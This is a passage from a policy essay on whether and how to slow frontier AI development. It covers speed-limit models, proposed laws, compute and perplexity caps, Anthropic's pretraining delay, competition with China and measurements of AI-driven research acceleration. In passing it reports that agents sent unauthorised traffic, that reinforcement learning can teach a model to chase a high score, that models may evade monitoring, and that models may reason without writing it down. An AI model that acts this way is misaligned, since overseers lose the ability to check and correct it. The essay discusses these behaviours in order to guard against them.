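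Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for speed applies to technology as a whole. Faster progress brings new dangers sooner, but also vaccines and other defences. If only AI capabilities sped up, defences might fall behind. In one of their examples, speeding up a single technology reduces the chance of survival to zero. Their results therefore offer little support for speeding up AI capabilities while safety research continues at its old pace.

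They also assume that governments respond well to danger. If a government answers faster progress with more safety measures, speeding up can lower the total risk even when ζ is somewhat above 1. But this holds only once society is giving up some consumption for safety, which begins about 25 years from now in their simulation. They concede that their model can exaggerate the benefit, because it assumes that one safety measure protects against every experiment running at the time. That is true of monitoring waste water for new viruses, but not of safety equipment that each laboratory must buy. They add that their paper is not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies, since strict regulation is one of the main things they expect growth to bring sooner.

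### A speed limit that adjusts

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two ways of learning. A company learns by doing when it scales up a technology and sees what happens, and by waiting when it keeps the technology at the same level while time passes. Learning by doing is risky because the company can't reverse the scale-up, and learning by waiting delays the benefits. The "level" can mean how far the company has developed the technology or how widely it has deployed it, so the model applies to frontier capabilities as well as diffusion.

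The company knows at least as much about the danger as the regulator does, but it is more willing to take risks than society is, because it bears too little of the harm or gets too much of the gain. For example, suppose the next step would bring society a gain of 10 if the technology is safe and a loss of 30 if it isn't, while the company would gain 10 or lose 10. Society should want the step only if the chance of harm is below 25%, but the company would take it at any chance below 50%.

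Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up the technology in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and knew only what it knows now. The company may scale up to the cap without paying anything, but may not exceed it. As tests or experience bring new information, the regulator decides how quickly to raise the cap. If the regulator in the example put the chance of harm at 35%, it would hold the cap steady until it had learned more.

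Their first theorem is that no other rule, including any tax, gives society a better worst-case guarantee than the cap. Society does at least as well under the cap as it would if the regulator ran the technology itself, whatever the company knows and however much it likes risk. A company that goes up to the cap does what the regulator would have done. If it stops earlier, it has seen a reason for caution, and a danger that worries a risk-loving company should worry society even more. In the example, a company that privately learned the chance of harm was 60% would stop voluntarily, and society would benefit from its knowledge.

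The drawback of this guarantee is that the cap can stop the company even when going ahead would benefit both it and society. If the company privately learned that the chance of harm was only 10%, for example, it would still have to wait until the regulator learned this too. The regulator can't simply trust the company, because a reckless company would make the same claim.

According to the second theorem, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that both provides this guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it halfway. The proof requires the technology to have a finite number of levels. A rule that also paid the company for going right up to the cap might provide the same guarantee at first. But the regulator would later want to stop paying, because society is better off if the company feels free to slow down when it sees a problem. Companies can more easily believe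 in and plan around a cap that the regulator has no reason to abandon.

Waiting can also give people time to make a dangerous technology safe, through safety research or new laws. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that both theorems still hold when this is possible, even if large systems are harder to make safe than small ones. The regulator then has two reasons to keep the cap low for a while: it learns more about the danger, and the danger may shrink.

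The model's biggest limitation is that it has only one developer and no rival country. If another developer without a cap can build the same dangerous system, capping the first may prevent little harm, and the competitive pressures in Armstrong and colleagues' race model apply again. The guarantee therefore applies most directly to a cap that covers every developer able to reach the frontier. The regulator must also be able to measure the level of the technology and punish any breach so severely that no company would risk it.

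Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say where the limit should be, who should set it or how to enforce it. The speed limits in Amodei's proposed law are aimed more narrowly, at recursive self-improvement. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because stronger models had not done significant harm and companies had learned a great deal by building them. They wrote this in June 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. An adaptive limit would have let companies keep scaling up while models were not doing significant harm, and could have been tightened in July after the disclosure.

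### Which assumptions favour which speed

The table lists the assumptions that do most to change the models' answers.

| Issue | Favours going faster | Favours going slower | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of more wealth | Each doubling of consumption adds as much wellbeing as the last | People who are already rich gain little from more | Jones |
| Length of life | AI greatly extends lives, and waiting wouldn't make it safer | AI mainly raises consumption | Jones |
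| Finding out about harm | Harm shows up only in use | Testing and time reveal it | Gans; Acemoglu and Lensman |
| Undoing mistakes | People can withdraw a harmful AI | They can't go back | Gans; Acemoglu and Lensman |
| Size of possible damage | Smaller than what AI produces | Larger, and growing with AI's capabilities | Acemoglu and Lensman |
| Main source of danger | Technology that already exists | Rushing to develop new technology | Trammell and Aschenbrenner |
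| Safety measures | They speed up along with AI | They fall behind as AI speeds up | Trammell and Aschenbrenner |
| Use of extra time | Nobody would make AI safer by waiting | Researchers and governments would reduce the danger | Koh and Sanguanmoo |

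## How would a slowdown be carried out, and would it hold?

Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit requires an agreed way to measure progress and a law that punishes companies for advancing too fast, but frontier AI doesn't yet have either.

Amodei's outline of a US law, from November 2026, brings together most of the tools that people have proposed. It has five principles, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026):

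1. Companies assess the risks of a frontier model whenever they start training it or using it internally, and publicly report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test and audit the models, and the regulator can block one that is too dangerous.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company, with about the same access as employees.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
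5. The law paces the frontier as a whole, either by capping the computing power companies spend on new capabilities or by blocking models that reach certain capabilities without adequate safeguards.

The speed limit and the pacing rule would slow a company down directly, while risk assessments, audits and evaluators do so only if someone acts on their findings.

### Evaluators inside the company

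Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026, and OpenAI soon did the same.

The companies haven't given evaluators everything an employee can see, because they also want to protect their trade secrets, Mowshowitz writes on thezvi. Even full access doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand what they see. OpenAI's own engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but didn't grasp what it meant until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*

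Rosenbacke and colleagues also point out that today's evaluators can inspect and warn but can't stop anything. They want each company to name the person who can stop a training run, and to show that this person has used or tested the power. They also want companies to publish how long they take to build a system and how long to check it. A company could do all this without slowing down, but outsiders would find out if it was building systems faster than it could check them.

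Evaluators may also be too lenient if the company they evaluate chooses them. The Decoder reports that, in a framework published in June, Anthropic proposed rating evaluators and assigning them to companies to prevent what it called "evaluator shopping".

### A waiting period between models

Under Amodei's speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day wait, during which it may use the new model only for work on alignment, safety and security.

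Researchers can still use the previous model during the 14-day wait, so they lose only the extra help the new one would have given them. But the wait applies to every new model, so the rule slows them down more when models arrive quickly. If a company finishes a better model once a year, it goes without the newest one about 4% of the time. If it finishes one every month, it goes without the newest one almost half the time.

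The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, estimates that if Anthropic's 14-day wait stayed in place throughout the period of rapid automation, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

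The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's version covers only significantly more capable models, so a company could avoid it by making many small upgrades. It could also stretch the exemption for safety work, because some tools, such as a program that finds errors in training code, make training both safer and faster. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work in its experiment.

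### Capability thresholds

Amodei would also tie progress to safeguards. For example, a regulator might bar companies from deploying a model that can help a beginner make a biological weapon until they can reliably prevent that use. The rule would delay only companies without good safeguards. UA.News reports that he prefers this approach to a cap on computing power and would leave the exact thresholds to the regulator.

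The regulator would have to judge how capable a model is and whether its safeguards are good enough. To block a model before training, it would also have to predict what the model could do. Lifland sees no way to avoid disputed judgement calls. He still wants the government to have the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh their own profits against the public's safety.

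A company can also write a risk report that satisfies the rules without revealing much. Mowshowitz says Anthropic has already written one safety document to comply with California's AI law and kept another as its real policy. He would like independent auditors to check the reports, but doesn't know how a law could make them hard to game.

OpenAI proposed a framework for regulation in June 2026. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the framework gave far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how to measure capabilities, set thresholds or create the bodies to assess models. Most of this work would fall to the government.

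### Caps on computing power

A regulator can count chips and meter electricity more easily than it can judge whether a model is dangerous. The simplest cap would limit the size of a single training run, but it's hard to know where to set the limit. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made companies report training runs above that size. A cap at the same level would have allowed most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

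The AI Futures Project would instead cap the computing power a company uses for AI research and development. This would also limit the smaller experiments that researchers use to find better methods, but customers could keep using existing models. A company might try to disguise research as customer service, so inspectors would need to see its records.

A cap on computing power has to be severe to slow a company down much. The leading US companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, and the Institute for Progress estimates from past trends that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about three months, and halving a company's computing power would set it back by only about that much.

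If the cap never rose, the delay would grow over time. If the company would otherwise have doubled its computing power every six months, it would fall another three months behind every half-year, so it would progress about half as fast. The remaining progress would come from better methods, which a cap can't easily stop people from thinking of.

### A limit on how well a model predicts text

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes a limit that would account for better methods. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions remain on new text. If the model always gives the correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

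Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called loss. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each correct token. A lower loss means better predictions. The loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, they began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, these figures correspond to perplexities of 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1.

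Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants companies to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until companies can better understand and monitor their models. For example, they might first need a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he hasn't proposed a first limit or a date.

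He acknowledges several weaknesses. Companies measure perplexity on different texts (OpenAI uses its own internal code), so their scores aren't directly comparable. Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any particular task, and nobody knows how low it can go. Near the lowest possible score, a tiny improvement might bring a large jump in ability.

The weakness that matters most for a speed limit is that perplexity leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing well at tasks such as writing code or solving scientific problems. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki on behalf of Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. His main evidence was OpenAI's own figures, which he set beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general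 measure of a model's abilities. Faisal reports these numbers:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capabilities score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

An agreement among companies not to go below a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, on thezvi, that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The limit might therefore have missed most of the progress of those years. OpenAI's pretraining has since improved quickly again.

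Kaplan also expects companies to game the measure. A company close to the limit could test its model on text that is harder to predict, or do less pretraining and more reinforcement learning. He thinks the shift to reinforcement learning might be less safe, because badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase a high score instead of doing what people want.

He would combine tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results, and companies would wait before using new models to build their successors. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, he concedes that models with better pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. This is one of the dangers Pachocki wants to limit.

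Kaplan's figures are a strong argument against using perplexity alone. But Pachocki had already called for other measurements too, so the two companies disagree less than they seem to. Neither has said at what score a company should stop.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's delay of its next model is one of the few slowdowns anyone has tried. The company moved the start of pretraining from November 2026 to January 2027, and Amodei says it will wait longer if security hasn't improved enough by then. It has reassigned dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to alignment, security and monitoring, and is reassigning more than 100 other employees. It has also fixed more than 18,000 internal security flaws and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal.

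Anthropic's researchers kept running smaller experiments during the delay, which Amodei admits will make up for some of it. The company also kept selling the new models it had released on 9 November, three weeks before he announced the delay.

Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's account of its pretraining delay. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the day pretraining begins. But Anthropic had told investors in October, in the documents for its stock market listing, that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. A company can face legal trouble for lying in such documents, so the delay is probably real. Embedded evaluators could confirm the dates, but only Anthropic can decide when its security is good enough to start.

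The AI Futures Project used a computer model of AI development to estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is small because research and development continues during the delay. By January, Anthropic will have better methods to use in the training run, so it makes up about 39 of the 42 lost days. Lifland thinks the true effect is slightly larger.

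The AI Futures Project wants to postpone superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), which gives it a reason to find the delay inadequate. But its model also estimates a much larger effect for Anthropic's 14-day wait, so it doesn't dismiss everything the company does. Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment. If the six weeks prevent someone from stealing Anthropic's model, they will have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same day they would have otherwise.

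### Would companies keep to it?

A company that slows down alone falls behind, so most plans require companies to slow down together. That may be illegal in the United States. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's essay (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs argue that subscribers would get less for their money, as car buyers would if car makers agreed to stop improving their cars.

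The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Their lead lawyer warned that AI could kill everyone if private agreements among profit-seeking companies determine how safe it is. To win, the plaintiffs will have to show that the executives made an agreement rather than just expressed similar opinions.

Amodei had expected this difficulty. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that he asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Altman's claim is true of measures a company takes alone, such as Anthropic's delay. It's less clear for the shared limits OpenAI wants, because companies would agree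 on them without the government. A law binding every company would avoid the problem and keep a reckless company from taking advantage of the others' restraint.

Some critics think the leading companies would benefit from such a law. Sacks accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get rules that suit it. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation approaching $1 trillion days before it called for the option of a pause in June. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture their regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas people are debating AI rules openly and are wary of the industry.

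Whether a slowdown favours the leading companies depends on how the government designs it. If every company had to stop training at once, the leaders would stay ahead. A waiting period that applied only to the most capable models would give their competitors a chance to catch up. If every company were limited to the same amount of computing power for research, the largest would have to give up the most. A fixed cost, such as paying for an audit, would hurt small companies more than large ones unless the law exempted them.

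### Would China catch up?

Chinese state media reacted badly to Amodei's September essay, in which he called for slowing China down as well as for cooperating with it. China Daily compared his plan to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", Tom's Hardware reports. The two governments have cooperated a little, agreeing that month to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

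ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down without an agreement and still stay ahead. Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, and the real gap may be larger because American companies often keep their best models secret for a while. Chinese companies save effort by training their models on the answers of American ones, copying methods that have already worked and buying training materials after the price has fallen. Without American models to learn from, China might be 13 or 14 months behind.

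If American companies released each model six months later, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap between them might hardly change. But delaying releases wouldn't slow the development of frontier models.

A cap on computing power would reduce American companies' lead. At the estimated loss of about three months per halving, they could give up half their computing power and still be about four months ahead. Giving up three-quarters would leave them about two weeks ahead. These figures may be too pessimistic, because a slower leader also gives its followers less to copy.

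American companies have also made their models harder to copy. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its protections reduced the data others could harvest by 90% to 99%, though it expects people to find ways around them. If the protections last, China will fall further behind whether or not the United States slows down, and the United States will have more time to use for a slowdown.

Even so, a lead of 7 to 14 months is too short to allow a slowdown of many years. Lifland thinks it would take that long to make the risk very small, so he considers an international agreement necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume it only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race.

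Amodei would rather slow China down too. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and he supports three bills that would tighten control over chips. Slowing China down could give American companies more time to be careful, but it could also make China less willing to negotiate, since its newspapers already describe pacing as a way to hold the country back.

### How could countries verify an agreement?

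Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a precedent for rivals inspecting each other. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned a whole class of missiles and let each side's inspectors visit the other's missile sites, watch workers destroy the missiles, and count what was left. The treaty worked even though the two governments deeply distrusted each other, but the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it.

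AI would be harder to inspect than missiles. A missile has one purpose, but the chips in a data centre can train a dangerous model one day and run a translation service the next, so an inspector would have to find out what the chips were doing. The inspector might learn trade secrets in the process. The two governments owned all their missiles, while private companies own most of the chips. Inspectors could also miss the spread of a better training method, which can be short enough to send in an email.

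A cap on computing power probably has the best chance of holding, because large data centres are hard to hide and inspectors can count the chips in them. A capability threshold or a limit on perplexity would be harder to verify, because each country would have to let its rival test its best models.

### What governments have accepted

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads or founders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of fixing problems, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026).

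Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it includes no penalties and leaves open who chooses the auditors. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the signers did acknowledge it might make sense to turn the promises into law later.

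According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House announced on 3 December that the companies are to have internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies therefore have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due.

The accord doesn't limit how fast a company may improve its models. An auditor might find a problem that persuades a company to delay a model, but can't order the delay. The accord could still make a later slowdown easier to enforce, because the auditors would already be working with the companies.

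On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. If countries agreed to ban this full recursive self-improvement, companies could still advance as fast as they liked with people in charge.

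Chip controls are the only one of these measures that a government now uses to slow frontier development, and the United States aims them at China rather than at its own companies.

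## Will AI capabilities keep rising whatever policy does?

Many people who want institutions to adapt to AI assume that it will keep getting more capable whatever governments do. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, plan their research around the expectation that capabilities will keep improving quickly and that highly capable models will remain widely available. Others go further and call the rise of AI inevitable. If they are right, governments would waste their time trying to slow it down. But "inevitable" can mean several things, some much more plausible than others.

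### Four kinds of inevitability

Someone who calls an AI capability inevitable may mean that somebody will develop it eventually, that somebody will develop it by a certain date, that a particular country will have it, or that everyone will.

Nuclear weapons show how different these claims are. After chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in 1938, somebody would probably have built a bomb eventually. The United States had one by 1945 only because it paid for a huge wartime programme. Germany never built one, although its scientists had discovered fission. More than 80 years later, just nine countries have nuclear weapons.

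Much of the case for adaptation doesn't depend on any of the four claims. Quicker clinical trials would help patients even if AI never improved again. Reforms meant for more capable AI make sense as long as such AI is likely; it doesn't have to be certain.

Defences against misuse are most valuable if dangerous capabilities become available to everyone. If only five companies had a model that could help design a virus, a government could concentrate on guarding those five. Once anyone could download the model, the government would have to make attacks harder to carry out and easier to survive. Which country builds the model matters less, since viruses and cyberattacks can cross borders.

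Adapting instead of slowing down is harder to justify, because it makes sense only if policy can't delay dangerous capabilities long enough to outweigh the drawbacks of slowing down. That doesn't follow from the capabilities being bound to come eventually. If a policy can postpone one by five years, institutions have five more years to get ready.

### The argument that nobody can stop it

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes the boldest case for inevitability, arguing that humanity will develop much the same technologies in much the same order whatever it decides. All three writers work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy.

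Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is that people often invent the same thing independently. In 1886 Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium, without knowing of each other's work. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues add that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after developing separately for more than 10,000 years, both had irrigation, street grids, money and tax officials. They conclude that once the necessary earlier inventions exist, the next one soon follows. They estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later.

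They then argue that economic demand will push AI towards replacing workers. A vacuum cleaner needs a person to operate it in each room, whereas robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They expect companies that use such machines to outcompete those that don't, and a country that refuses them to fall far behind.

Barnett and colleagues argue that a technology offering quick and overwhelming advantages will eventually arrive. They accept that governments may be able to delay or regulate it, but not that they can give it up. Simultaneous invention is also weaker evidence about policy than they suggest. Stopping Hall alone would have achieved nothing, because Héroult would still have found the process that year, but a rule that bound both of them might have achieved a good deal.

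Luke Drago objects in *Technocalvinism* that societies don't always converge on the same technologies. People in ancient Mexico, for example, put wheels on toys but never built carts. He also complains that the claim narrows over the course of the essay he is criticizing, from nearly all technologies to those with a decisive advantage. The narrower claim can't be disproved, because its defenders can say that any technology people gave up had no decisive advantage. This is a good objection to a general law of history, but a weaker one to the claim about AI, since nearly everyone in the debate expects advanced AI to give its owners a large advantage.

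Drago argues more convincingly that people's choices made modern AI arrive sooner. Google published the research behind today's language models when it could have kept it secret, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit with donors who expected no return. If choices can speed up a technology, they can presumably slow it down too. In an online post, the researcher Jan Kulveit adds that Barnett and colleagues ignore the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together.

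Even if full automation is inevitable, it doesn't follow that anyone should speed it up. Barnett and colleagues accept this and argue separately that automation would cure diseases and create great wealth. Those benefits justify speeding it up only if they outweigh the risks of haste, whether or not automation is inevitable.

### Technologies that people held back

Grace lists human cloning, nuclear energy and genetically modified food among the valuable technologies that people have slowed down out of concern for safety or ethics. But people can also neglect a technology because few want it or it costs too much, so these cases help us judge AI only if regulation caused the slowdown.

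Weak demand has been the main restraint on human cloning. Scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep in 1996, but nobody is known to have cloned a person since. Many countries forbid it, and the stigma is strong even where no law does. But few people want a clone, and the method was unreliable, producing one lamb from 277 eggs. Barnett and colleagues point out that cloning would take decades to give a country any advantage. AI companies can earn money from a new model within weeks, so they have a much stronger reason to go ahead.

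Cost explains more of the history of nuclear power in the United States. Electricity companies were cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, several years before the accident at Three Mile Island, because building costs were rising and demand was growing more slowly than they had expected. Regulation contributed by raising those costs. Other governments made different choices. France now gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, while Germany closed its last reactors in 2023.

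Barnett and colleagues reply that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal and gas could replace it. The objection is fair, but AI also has a partial substitute, because customers who can't get the next model can keep using the current one. Most business customers don't use the newest models. The current model is a poor substitute only for those whose rivals have the next one, such as a bank defending itself against hackers who have the newer model.

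Regulation mattered most for genetically modified crops. American farmers grow them on more than 90% of the land they plant with maize, soya and cotton, so the crops are clearly profitable. The European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004, and its farmers still grow only one, a type of maize. The restrictions were popular because many European shoppers didn't want to eat modified food. Europe has gone without the technology for decades, but American companies kept developing it, and European farmers feed their animals imported modified soya. A single country or bloc could probably keep AI out of its schools or hospitals in the same way, without doing much to slow the development of the most advanced systems.

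Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons a better test than any of these, because they have no substitute. They note that many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and only nine have them today. Treaties, American protection of allies and the difficulty of making the bomb's material all helped limit their spread. Barnett and colleagues' encryption example supports their argument better. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption software, but the attempt collapsed within five years as people copied the software over the internet.

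Training a frontier AI model takes scarce equipment, as building a nuclear bomb does, but people can copy a finished model as easily as any other file. Governments therefore have a better chance of delaying a new capability than of containing it once somebody publishes the model.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Policy may still fail to delay AI if progress is accelerating too quickly for governments to respond. Companies and outside researchers have tried to measure how much AI now contributes to its own improvement, and their results differ widely.

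OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish tasks its researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate without human help rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models for customers.

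Doubling an AI agent's success rate can more than double the time it saves. If someone needs half an hour to check an agent's work on a three-hour task, a 23% success rate saves about 11 minutes per task on average, and a 46% rate saves about 53.

OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The success rate also doesn't measure where the ideas come from. Researchers credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, but some who worked on pretraining its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent.

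Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses a stricter standard. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. On a well-known benchmark, Claude Mythos reached the same success rate on four-hour tasks. Real research is messier than a benchmark, so he thinks forecasts based on such tests are far too fast.

None of these figures measures how fast models are improving. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure this at Anthropic by examining internal data and interviewing staff for 11 weeks. It concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno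 a la IA* (2026). On that estimate, without AI's help Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as in the earlier period.

Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff hadn't expected a substantial speed-up, so they probably weren't looking for evidence of one. But METR's study has major limitations. It relies on tasks that are easy to score, and progress may have been unusually slow in the years used for comparison. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

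Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others a "roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That concern is reasonable, but without the evidence, outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

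Employees' estimates are much higher. In informal polls reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

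Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in AI progress. In October 2026 it surveyed 12 of its senior leaders and specialists and tracked its models on an index of 92 tests, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI was writing more than three-quarters of the company's production code, but people still had to correct about 88% of the changes.

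The index rose about 30% faster after 1 April, by 0.118 points a month compared with 0.091 before. Google DeepMind reported "no significant speed-up" because, with only a few months of data, it couldn't rule out chance. Its estimate is close to the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic, so the two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest.

Google co-founder Sergey Brin sounded more confident around the same time. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* reports that he said Google was starting on the path to recursive self-improvement, because its Gemini models were already helping to create the next version. But the company credited Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more investment and computing power rather than to AI's help, so models can help build their successors without making the work much faster.

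AI does worse when it does open-ended research alone. Most tests of AI's research ability use tasks where success is easy to verify, and agents have improved rapidly on those. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between such tasks and open-ended ones, where researchers often can't tell at first whether an idea is working and may have to go back and try another.

Kapoor and other researchers tested this with two papers that weren't yet published. They gave AI agents each paper's main question, thousands of dollars and six days. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains that the agents proposed some impressive ideas but soon dropped them after testing them on poor data. The agents also stopped with more than half of their budget for AI models unspent, and responded to criticism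 by adding caveats rather than changing their approach.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor, who helped run the study, has long doubted that AI would soon transform society, though he plans to repeat the test with newer models.

These results are compatible because METR looked at people and AI working together, whereas Kapoor's team tested AI by itself. AI can double the speed of a company's research by writing code and running experiments while people still decide what to try. Full recursive self-improvement requires AI to succeed by itself, and the agents Kapoor's team tested didn't.

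Rapid progress also isn't evidence that policy can't slow it. If METR is right that AI causes most of the acceleration at Anthropic, limiting the use of AI in AI research could undo much of that acceleration.

### What could slow AI down

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at Google DeepMind, examines what might slow progress from human-level AI to superintelligence, which it describes as AI more capable than large organisations of people. It lists seven possible obstacles and, for each, something that might overcome it.

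| Possible brake | How it would slow AI | What might overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Companies run out of good material to train on | Simulations and data that AI generates |
| Resources | Money, chips and energy can't keep growing fast enough | Revenue from AI, more efficient methods |
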